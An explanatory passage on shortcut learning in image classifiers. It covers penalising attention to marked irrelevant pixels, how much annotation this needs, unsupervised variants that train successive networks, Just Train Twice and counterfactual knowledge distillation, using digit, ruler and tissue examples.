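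They tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test. With the squares marked, its test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same design scored on digits without squares.

An engineer can't choose λ the usual way, by maximizing validation accuracy, when the validation images contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary prediction loss.

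Marking images takes work, but a small share of them can be enough. In a toy dataset with two equally good rules, marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the total, was enough to make the network switch rules. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough. An annotator could also outline the lesion and mark everything else as irrelevant, which covers background cues that no one has identified. In the toy dataset, marking all but the relevant pixels allowed a network to reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

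Because the marks only show where evidence should come from, they can't be used to distinguish a tumour's texture from a stain on the same tissue. The penalty also covers only slight changes to a pixel, so a network could satisfy it and still respond to a large change.

### When nobody has identified the cue

Ross and colleagues also propose a version that needs no marks. It trains one network, finds the pixels that network is most sensitive to, and trains a second network with a penalty for using them. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different evidence, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy, but a later one began to use some of the squares again. The expert could reject that network because the squares were easy to recognize. If each network relied on different scattered pixels, the expert would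 have no basis for choosing, and the wrong network might score highest on a held-out test from the same source.

Other methods infer the cue from a network's mistakes. Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender describe, trains one network, then trains a final one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. This would work well in the ruler example, because a first network that followed the ruler would misclassify exactly the 1,000 photographs in which the ruler points the wrong way. Giving those photographs nine times the weight would balance the data. But if the ruler predicted every label correctly, the first network would make no mistakes to learn from. In real data, a network also makes mistakes because images are hard or labels are wrong, and giving those examples more weight doesn't remove a cue.

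*Let Samples Speak* (2025), which proposes an alternative, argues that methods of this kind often perform poorly because they rely on such indirect signs of the cue. Delzer and Bender reported more encouraging results for counterfactual knowledge distillation in their comparison, but it depends on a teacher to judge the altered images. There may be no suitable teacher for a tissue texture that no pathologist can see.
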